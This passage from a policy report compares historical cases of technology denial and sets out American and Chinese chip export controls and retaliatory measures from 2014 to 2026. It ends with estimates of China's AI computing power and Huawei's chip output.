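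The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that civilian industry and the East European allies bore the shortages. It still expected slow computers to hold back missile defence and large command systems. Espionage and smuggling filled some of the gaps, and in 1982 the CIA believed that they supplied the overwhelming share of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union obtained. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The licensing papers falsely described the tools as older models or as spare parts for a civilian plant.

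Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked, though they also call its results mixed. The embargo and the Soviet Union's own economy both kept the country short of good computers. The embargo did not create a rival supplier. Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, so no third country could use them to escape American controls. CoCom closed because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

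### India's supercomputers and rocket engines

India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer in the mid-1980s. American officials worried that it would help India design nuclear weapons and missiles, and after long negotiations they approved only a smaller model for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing. In 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which divided each calculation among many ordinary processors working at once. In theory it was about as fast as the Cray that India had wanted, but programmers had to rewrite their software to approach that speed.

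The processors were British and on open sale. India managed in about three years because it only had to replace the product that Washington controlled, not the industry that made the components. American limits on computer exports weakened in the 1990s, but India had little to do with it. Ordinary processors, most of them American, had become so fast that a buyer could combine uncontrolled parts to reach a level of performance that was controlled.

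Rocket engines took much longer. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines from Russia and the knowledge needed to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and can lift heavier satellites than other engines can with the same weight of fuel. The United States said the deal broke Missile Technology Control Regime rules and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. Critics found this odd because a cryogenic rocket takes hours to fuel before launch, which makes it a poor missile. In 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the manufacturing knowledge and sell India finished rocket stages instead.

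India approved its own cryogenic programme in 1994. Its first flight failed in 2010 and the second succeeded in January 2014, about twenty years after the refusal. This is the clearest case of denial prompting self-sufficiency, because India had planned to import the technology and started a full programme only when it could not. The Russian stages carried Indian satellites from 2001, which made waiting easier and may well have made the programme less urgent. The control ended as Washington's relations with India improved and India joined the missile regime in 2016, not because India began selling engines to others.

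### Intel's processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

The Chinese supercomputer case is the usual evidence that denial backfires quickly. China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, had been the world's fastest computer since June 2013. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported that American officials told Intel in 2014 that further sales would need a licence, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* named three supercomputing centres and the defence university that had built Tianhe-2, and said that officials believed two of the university's machines were being used in nuclear weapons work.

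Sixteen months later a different Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using processors designed in China. It performed 93 quadrillion operations a second (93 petaflops) on the standard ranking test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2.

Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a computer with more than 40,000 of them. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the refusal probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable, because its designers had always meant to use the new Chinese chip. An earlier chip in the same line had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. According to insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015), a director at the defence university also said that China had planned, before the refusal, to build a 100-petaflop machine by the end of its then-current five-year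 plan.

The refusal did affect Tianhe-2, which was due for an upgrade with new Intel chips. Feldman thought the upgraded machine would probably have approached 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the world ranking, told the supercomputing conference SC16 in 2016 that the upgraded machine was not ready. It appeared in 2018, about three years after the refusal, with Chinese-made accelerators in place of Intel's. It reached about 61 petaflops, well short of its target. TaihuLight is better evidence of an ambition that existed before the refusal.

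TaihuLight was also less impressive than its ranking suggested. The standard test measures raw calculation speed, but many scientific programs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. On HPCG (2016), a benchmark that imitates those programs, TaihuLight came third, behind the Intel-based Tianhe-2 and Japan's K computer, which had only about a ninth of TaihuLight's speed on the standard test. TaihuLight's designers had saved money and electricity by giving it little memory, which was also slow. Still, it ran real simulations well enough for three of them to become finalists for the field's main prize, and Dongarra concluded that it was not "just a stunt machine".

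The United States responded to the domestic substitute by restricting more of China's supercomputing industry. In 2019 it listed the computer maker Sugon, its chip affiliates and a research institute in Wuxi, according to Winston & Strawn's *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019). In 2021 it added TaihuLight's host centre and Sunway Microelectronics, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

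### Satellites without American parts

In the late 1990s a congressional investigation found that American satellite makers had given Chinese engineers unlicensed help after Chinese rockets failed. In response, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list from March 1999. Under munitions rules, one controlled American part could bring an entire foreign satellite under American law, and even sales to close allies needed licences that were slow and uncertain to obtain.

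The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed the controlled parts out of a version of its Spacebus satellite and marketed it as free of them. Chinese rockets began launching these satellites in 2005. According to a commonly quoted industry figure, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before the change to about 50% in 2008.

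The drop in market share is evidence of harm, but the satellites sold as free of American parts can explain only a little of it, because Alcatel and Thales built only a handful. American firms also lost customers who had no interest in Chinese rockets but wanted to avoid the paperwork. European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market was small enough for a few orders to shift market shares, and demand had collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000.

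Building satellites without controlled American parts proved harder than Thales Alenia Space's advertising implied. American investigators found that some of the supposedly uncontrolled components fell under the munitions rules, and in 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over its exports. Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the satellites. By then Congress had authorised looser rules, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's export control list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

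The United States relaxed its rules where they were costing it sales to friendly countries, but kept them in place for China, the country it was worried about. Meanwhile, China developed its own large communications satellite and sold it, with launch included, to Nigeria, Venezuela, Pakistan and Bolivia. The Nigerian satellite failed after about eighteen months in orbit, and China replaced it. The sales were modest and the buyers were seldom the main customers of American firms, but this refusal came closer to creating a new exporter than any other described here.

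### GPS and its rivals

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although it had not been refused GPS. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and let civilians everywhere use it for free, but it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000 and kept the ability to withdraw it. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, largely so that European transport and industry would not rely on a foreign military. EU governments approved it in 2002 over American objections, and it began offering services in December 2016. Galileo supports the prediction from Clayton and colleagues' model that countries will hedge even if no one has cut them off.

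China's government approved its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. Chinese accounts often trace the system instead to 1996, when the armed forces are said to have lost the GPS signal while firing missiles into the waters near Taiwan, but no independent evidence confirms the story. China joined Europe's Galileo system as a partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive parts, and it concentrated on BeiDou. That refusal may have mattered more than the missile incident. BeiDou covered the whole world by 2020.

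Both substitutes work well, and most new smartphones combine their signals with those of GPS. The United States can no longer deprive the world of satellite navigation by switching off its own system. It adapted by reaching an agreement with Europe in 2004 to arrange Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them in a war zone without jamming their own. China reportedly gives Pakistan's armed forces access to BeiDou's restricted military signal. If so, China supplies a kind of service that the United States had reserved for its allies.

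### The end of Condor II

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on a ballistic missile called Condor II, meant to carry a half-tonne warhead about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina led the development, Iraq provided much of the money, and a network of European companies supplied expertise and equipment. None of the three countries could make everything the project needed, so it was easy to disrupt.

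The United States and six other industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 and pressured the companies. In 1988 American authorities arrested members of a ring trying to smuggle missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt pulled out soon afterwards. Argentina's government cancelled the missile in the early 1990s, gave up the main components and joined the regime in 1993. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's own version.

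Denial of technology slowed the missile's development and made it more expensive, but Argentina had other reasons to abandon it. The country was deeply in debt and wanted American support. Its elected government, which had followed a military dictatorship, also had little interest in protecting an air force project that it did not fully control. A more determined government might have kept the project going despite the same shortages. India faced pressure from the same export-control regime and continued with its rockets.

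### What the comparison suggests

| Case | Result for the refused state | Time needed | Supplier's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Copies of IBM machines, increasingly out of date | 9 years from IBM's announcement to the public showing of most models | Lasted until 1994, with much smuggling |
| Indian supercomputers | A usable machine with British processors | About 3 years | Loosened as ordinary processors improved |
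| Indian rocket engines | A working engine | About 20 years | Ended for India when it joined the regime |
| Chinese supercomputers | Chinese accelerators for the upgrade of Tianhe-2 | About 3 years | Widened |
| Commercial satellites | A few European satellites, then Chinese ones | About 6 years to the first European launch | Relaxed for allies, kept for China |
| GPS (feared denial) | Galileo and BeiDou | 17 years from proposal to first services for Galileo; 26 from approval to global service for BeiDou | Worldwide denial no longer possible |
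| Condor II | None | Never completed | Lasted |

States found substitutes quickly when they could still buy important parts elsewhere or had been working on the technology for years. India had British processors, and the defence university in China kept Intel's main processors in its upgraded machine and replaced only the accelerators. Substitution was slow when a state had to learn a whole technology. A control on one product is therefore likely to fail sooner than a control on the parts and machines needed to make it, provided the countries supplying them cooperate.

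The usefulness of a late substitute also depended on whether the technology was still improving. A rocket engine that arrives twenty years late can still put a satellite into orbit, and a late navigation system can still locate a ship. Soviet engineers copied an IBM computer in less than half the time India took to develop its engine, but by then IBM was selling a better one. AI chips seem much more like the computers, because they are still improving.

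The argument that denying technology is self-defeating is weakest in its last step, the claim that new suppliers cause controls to fail. Only the satellite and navigation cases produced a supplier that mattered outside its own country, and navigation services are free, so price could not keep users on GPS. In the other cases, controls weakened because the technology became common, politics changed, or companies in the state imposing the controls were losing business.

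### How far the cases apply to AI

Historians and officials remember most of these seven cases because something dramatic happened. States that wanted a technology, were refused it and quietly gave up leave few documents, as do states that would have built the technology but found it easier to keep importing. Nobody can therefore calculate from this list how often denial leads to a substitute. The list can show that a particular outcome is possible, and it can expose a bad explanation, as the dates do with TaihuLight.

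The Soviet Union is in some ways a poor precedent for China. Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that the Soviet economy was largely separate, whereas American chip firms earned 30% to 40% of their revenue from Chinese customers when the United States tightened its controls in 2022. Galeev and Sastry add that China can retaliate with critical minerals, sells its technology abroad, and has recruited specialists from companies such as ASML and TSMC. The Soviet Union could do almost none of this. They also note that CoCom was in place before transistors transformed electronics, while Washington is trying to assemble a coalition after the competition has begun. China is therefore better placed than the Soviet Union was to build substitutes for restricted technology and find buyers for them.

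Other differences favour the supplier. The CIA found that documents had helped the designers of Ryad more than captured IBM machines did, but a modern chip factory depends on equipment that nobody can reproduce from a manual, such as ASML's lithography machines. The cost of keeping up is also rising much faster than it did for rockets or navigation satellites. If the cost of leading AI systems kept growing at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give, then by the time a country had spent five years matching today's best systems, the newest ones would cost between 32 and about 500 times as much. Almost no state could afford them, though many military uses may not need them.

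## American and Chinese restrictions in the official record, 2014 to 2026

China adopted a national plan for its own chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began its main series of chip controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The controls therefore cannot have caused the plan, just as the American refusal to supply Intel processors in 2015 came too late to explain the TaihuLight supercomputer. The controls may still have made China spend more or choose different projects, and China's plans may have helped cause the controls.

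### China's plans before the main American controls

In June 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines for making every part of the country's chip industry world-leading by 2030. In September the government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan, a little over $20 billion. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial plan, followed in May 2015. Its targets were for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and important materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

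Before these plans, a 2006 science plan had already called for less reliance on foreign technology and set up large state projects for chips and chipmaking machines. By 2013 China was spending about $230 billion a year on imported chips, more than on crude oil. That same year, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave Chinese officials a security reason to distrust American hardware. The import bill and the fear of spying are enough to explain the 2014 plan, without any foreign refusal to sell to China.

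The Congressional Research Service describes American policy before 2018 as fairly open. American companies could sell China a wide range of chips, tools and services, and some of those sales helped the Chinese industry develop. But Western governments had limited China's access to the most advanced chipmaking tools since the Cold War, and Washington denied it the Intel processors three months before Made in China 2025 appeared.

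China was therefore pursuing self-sufficiency while it could still buy most of what it wanted. This looks more like ambition than a reaction to being denied access, although fear of a future cut-off could also explain it.

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. President Trump intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board.

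The ban enforced sanctions on Iran and was not a response to any Chinese chip policy, but it showed Chinese officials that one American order could stop a large company within weeks.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan, so in 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December the department listed SMIC, China's largest foundry.

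Listing individual companies left obvious loopholes. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some research teams to Honor. The Commerce Department did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

China's leaders became more explicit about self-reliance in these years. The five-year plan of March 2021 described it as strategic support for the country's development. The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan for a second phase in October 2019 and 344 billion for a third in May 2024. Those increases may owe less to the controls than they appear to. The fund's managers were already raising money for the second phase before the ZTE ban, and China's economy grew by about half between the first two phases. Relative to the economy, the second phase was no larger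 than the first, and the third was roughly a fifth larger than the second.

The fund's size fits a modest acceleration after the 2022 controls better than a sharp change in 2018. But local governments, state banks and tax offices also support chip companies, and the fund's total does not separate money for products that Washington had blocked from money for products that China could still import.

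### How American officials measured chips

The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the tools for making advanced processors and memory, to any buyer in China, even one with no known connection to the armed forces. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help Chinese factories that made such chips.

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These versions of its A100 and H100 calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

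In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, dropped the limit on data exchange. Officials wanted to "close loopholes", according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new thresholds used two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much calculation a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

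A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the work in running an AI model, and each counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different format. An H100, for example, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 in both formats.

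Performance density measures how much of that calculation the manufacturer fits into each square millimetre:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres

Without this second number, a company could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could reconnect them.

Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip falls into the most restricted group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A less restricted group begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Three Nvidia chips compare as follows:

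| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | More than three times the upper TPP limit |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Slightly above both upper limits |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Slightly below 2,400 and 3.2, so outside both groups |

The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the new rules covered it. Nvidia announced the H20 the next month. It reused the H100's design with fewer active cores, which put both scores just under the limits. But it kept a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and moved data faster than the original H100. Faster data movement helps when a trained model answers users, because the processor often has to wait for data. The H20 could therefore be much more than 15% as useful as the H100 for this work, even though it had only 15% of the TPP.

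Chinese companies also tried to stay on the permitted side of the thresholds. The memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell outside the 2022 rules.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made despite the controls, which gave officials evidence of Chinese progress. The American rules of 2 December 2024 focused on China's ability to make such chips. They added 140 entities to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. They also introduced two new foreign direct product rules, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) explains.

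The Congressional Research Service found many remaining gaps in the controls. CXMT was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American tools. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, stayed on an American list of trusted buyers until December 2024. Companies could often anticipate new controls and stockpile. In 2025 Cadence, an American supplier, pleaded guilty over sales of chip design software to the defence university that built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, including some made after Washington had listed the university.

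Most American chip rules up to 2024 responded to something companies had done, such as redesigning a product, moving a business or making a better chip. None responded to a particular Chinese export restriction. The American side of the action-reaction pattern was largely a contest between regulators and firms, including American firms.

### A worldwide rule and chips for a share of the money

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three groups:

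- The United States and 18 partners could obtain chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries could buy limited amounts. The basic allowance for each was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining computing power through third countries, but to do this it limited many states that Washington had no dispute with. In May 2025, after protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

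The administration tried another way to limit the market for Chinese chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes official guidance, also from May, which warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules because Huawei had probably developed them with controlled American technology. If foreign buyers obey this guidance, even a Chinese chip good enough to replace Nvidia's might not weaken the controls much.

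In April the US government required Nvidia to get a licence to export the H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in July for selling China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. His argument resembles the strategy in Clayton and colleagues' model, where a dominant supplier keeps its product available so that customers don't build their own.

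In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is almost seven times the H20's. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. It required independent testing in the United States and capped the total computing power of each product's sales to China at half that of its sales to American customers.

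The payments to the US Treasury raise a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids the Commerce Department from charging for licences. They also weaken the official case for control, because a payment doesn't make a dangerous chip safer for China to have. The sales make more sense if officials thought the chip was not very dangerous, or that Chinese dependence on Nvidia was worth some risk.

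After Washington approved Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese officials questioned its security and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In September 2025 China's market regulator found that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which it had approved an acquisition in 2020. One condition required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which helped them build up stocks. In November officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

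Foreign chip sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing lets companies choose what to buy, and by 2025 it was often deciding for them. The Congressional Research Service offers another reading of this pressure, that Beijing was pressing for something better than the H20. Seeking better imports is compatible with protecting domestic makers, because a government can use imported chips where domestic ones are too slow and protect the market for domestic chips elsewhere. The pressure also does not show what Beijing would have done without the 2022 controls, because American rules had changed several times in three years, which gives any buyer a reason to keep an alternative.

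### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent them in other countries. The American rules of 2023 restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover data centres that kept the chips and sold their computing power. Demand for chips then rose in countries near China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

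The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026. Commentators have given different dates because the bureau's press release is dated 15 November and the rule took effect only when the Federal Register published it, on 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it is already binding, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

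A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Those are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies to the sum of the TPP of all the chips to which these customers have access. For the H100:

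12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The limit allows at most 757 chips. Press reports, including one from The Vanguard USA (2026), round this to 750. A fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips as each chip improves. With Nvidia's newer B300, which has a TPP of about 54,000, the limit comes at 223 chips.

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted customers use, not to the data centre's total capacity. A Japanese data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent up to 757 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the new threshold. A centre with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would also stay below the threshold, at about 9.5 million TPP, but the customer would be using more than half of the centre's computing power. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already require a licence in that situation.

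The rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that rents the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company. Chip sellers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

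An operator that bought chips lawfully still needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing to restricted companies. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, provided the supplier reports it.

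The rule as written covers only chips that leave the country. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in American data centres, which remains a large gap.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. This raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. A Malaysian company therefore needs a US licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips, while an American competitor there does not. Most deliveries to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, but the applications carry a presumption of approval.

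New limits also apply to chip design. Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is outside the controls, especially if its designer is in a restricted or newly added country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval.

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model parameters. Washington can still restrict models in other ways, as it did with the June 2026 licensing order on Anthropic's models. The bureau kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule is stricter in one respect than the old one, which allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The two amounts measure different things, because the old allowance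 counted chips shipped to any customer and the new limit counts only what restricted companies use.

Some of this may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law covering remote access, which Congress has not passed. Officials have tried to reduce this legal risk by regulating the chips and what their holders do with them. The bureau's statement that some earlier rentals broke the 2023 rules is harder to reconcile with its previous advice.

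### China's controls on minerals and companies

China's restrictions on minerals followed American or allied measures closely:

| Chinese measure | Announced | Most recent step by the other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | 3 July 2023 | Dutch licences for chipmaking tools, 30 June | 3 days |
| Export licences for more types of graphite | 20 October 2023 | American chip and tool rules, 17 October | 3 days |
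| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 3 December 2024 | American chip and tool rules, 2 December | 1 day |
| Export licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | American tariffs, 2 April | 2 days |
| Wider controls on rare earths | 9 October 2025 | Affiliates Rule in force, 29 September | 10 days |

The December 2024 ban is China's clearest reply. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes it as a response to the American rules of the previous day. China imposed the April 2025 controls in response to tariffs, so the exchange had already spread well beyond chips. Officials cannot write rules for a whole group of minerals in a day, so China must have prepared several of these measures in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. Its legal preparations go back to 2017, before the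 ZTE ban, when the Commerce Ministry published a draft export control law. The law took effect in December 2020.

The Affiliates Rule was an American attempt to stop companies on the Entity List from trading through subsidiaries. It automatically extended their restrictions to any business that was at least 50% owned by companies on the list. China's controls of October 2025 copied another American method. They required foreign manufacturers to get Chinese licences for some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. China was to review applications individually if they involved advanced chips or AI with possible military uses.

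China's controls on mineral exports gave it leverage in negotiations over American restrictions. In May 2025 the United States required licences for sales of chip design software to China, and it lifted the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a larger exchange in South Korea that autumn. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, while China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's 2023 licensing requirement for gallium and germanium stayed in force.

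Both governments have since extended their suspensions, but only by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to the same day, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its suspension of the minerals ban now runs until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

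China announced that last extension on 24 November, five days after the American remote-access rule took effect. Its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, saying that the rule broke an understanding between Trump and Xi. China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, but it did not, so one restriction does not always lead to another, at least not quickly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

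China has also restricted the sale of AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that Chinese entrepreneurs had founded and later moved to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry began reviewing whether the deal complied with its technology export rules, and the Chinese authorities then blocked it. No specific American rule seems to have prompted the decision. It kept Chinese expertise from an American competitor and showed other founders that moving a company abroad might not free it from Chinese control.

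### Reading motives from official documents

American officials have given two reasons for the chip controls. The bureau presented the 2023 rules as a response to China's military modernisation. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also said that the new controls would "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize", or learn to make at home, technologies that threatened American security, as MeriTalk reported. By then Washington openly wanted to prevent Chinese self-sufficiency, at least in technologies with military uses.

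China's 2014 plan complicates the claim that denial prompts self-sufficiency, because it gave American officials a reason to restrict chipmaking tools. The restrictions then gave China a reason to make those tools itself. The fund and the targets existed before 2018, but the strongest signs of added urgency came afterwards, in the 2021 five-year plan, the larger third phase of the fund and the pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips.

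The stated military aim is plausible, but American officials have an incentive to emphasise it because American export control law is based on national security and foreign policy. Chinese officials have a similar incentive, since their law also allows them to restrict goods on security grounds. A document that mentions security may therefore reveal little about whether officials were afraid, wanted a trade advantage or were answering critics at home.

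The concessions governments make in negotiations are often more informative. Washington gave up the software controls in exchange for magnets and allowed H200 sales for a share of the revenue, which suggests that it did not regard every restriction as essential to its safety. But different officials may want different things. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's own announcement, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule came shortly after the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, when critics of China were pressing for tighter controls. Within days Trump was lobbying for Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls, to return as Nvidia's chief executive. These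 events fit the competing explanation that Kot reviews, which is based on domestic politics.

The security dilemma also predicts that a threatened state will relax after credible reassurance. China has not relaxed. Its leaders' proposals for the 2026–2030 plan, published within days of the October 2025 truce, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies. But the truce was poor reassurance, because a chip factory takes several years to build, and the first suspensions lasted one year and the extensions two months. The proposals are therefore weaker evidence of ambition than they appear.

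## Measurements of chips and computing power: what China can make, buy and rent

China probably had about 14% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting the chips it had made, bought, smuggled in or rented abroad. The share could be anywhere between 9% and 24%. Nobody publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, customs records, court cases and satellite images.

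Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip that calculates half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent. The unit leaves out memory, so it undervalues a chip like the H20, which calculates slowly but moves data fast. It also does not account for software getting more use out of some chips than others, so it overstates the usable computing power of Huawei's chips.

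### What Huawei can make

The most detailed estimate of Huawei's output comes from Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Epoch AI worked out how much memory of each kind Huawei could obtain and how many Ascend chips that memory would supply. It arrived at 1.5 million chips for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from | Approximate H100-equivalents |
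|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.77, the ratio in ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The column adds up to 870,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. About two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Each 910C counts for more than its successor, the 950, probably because it contains much more silicon.

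Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with computing power equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026.

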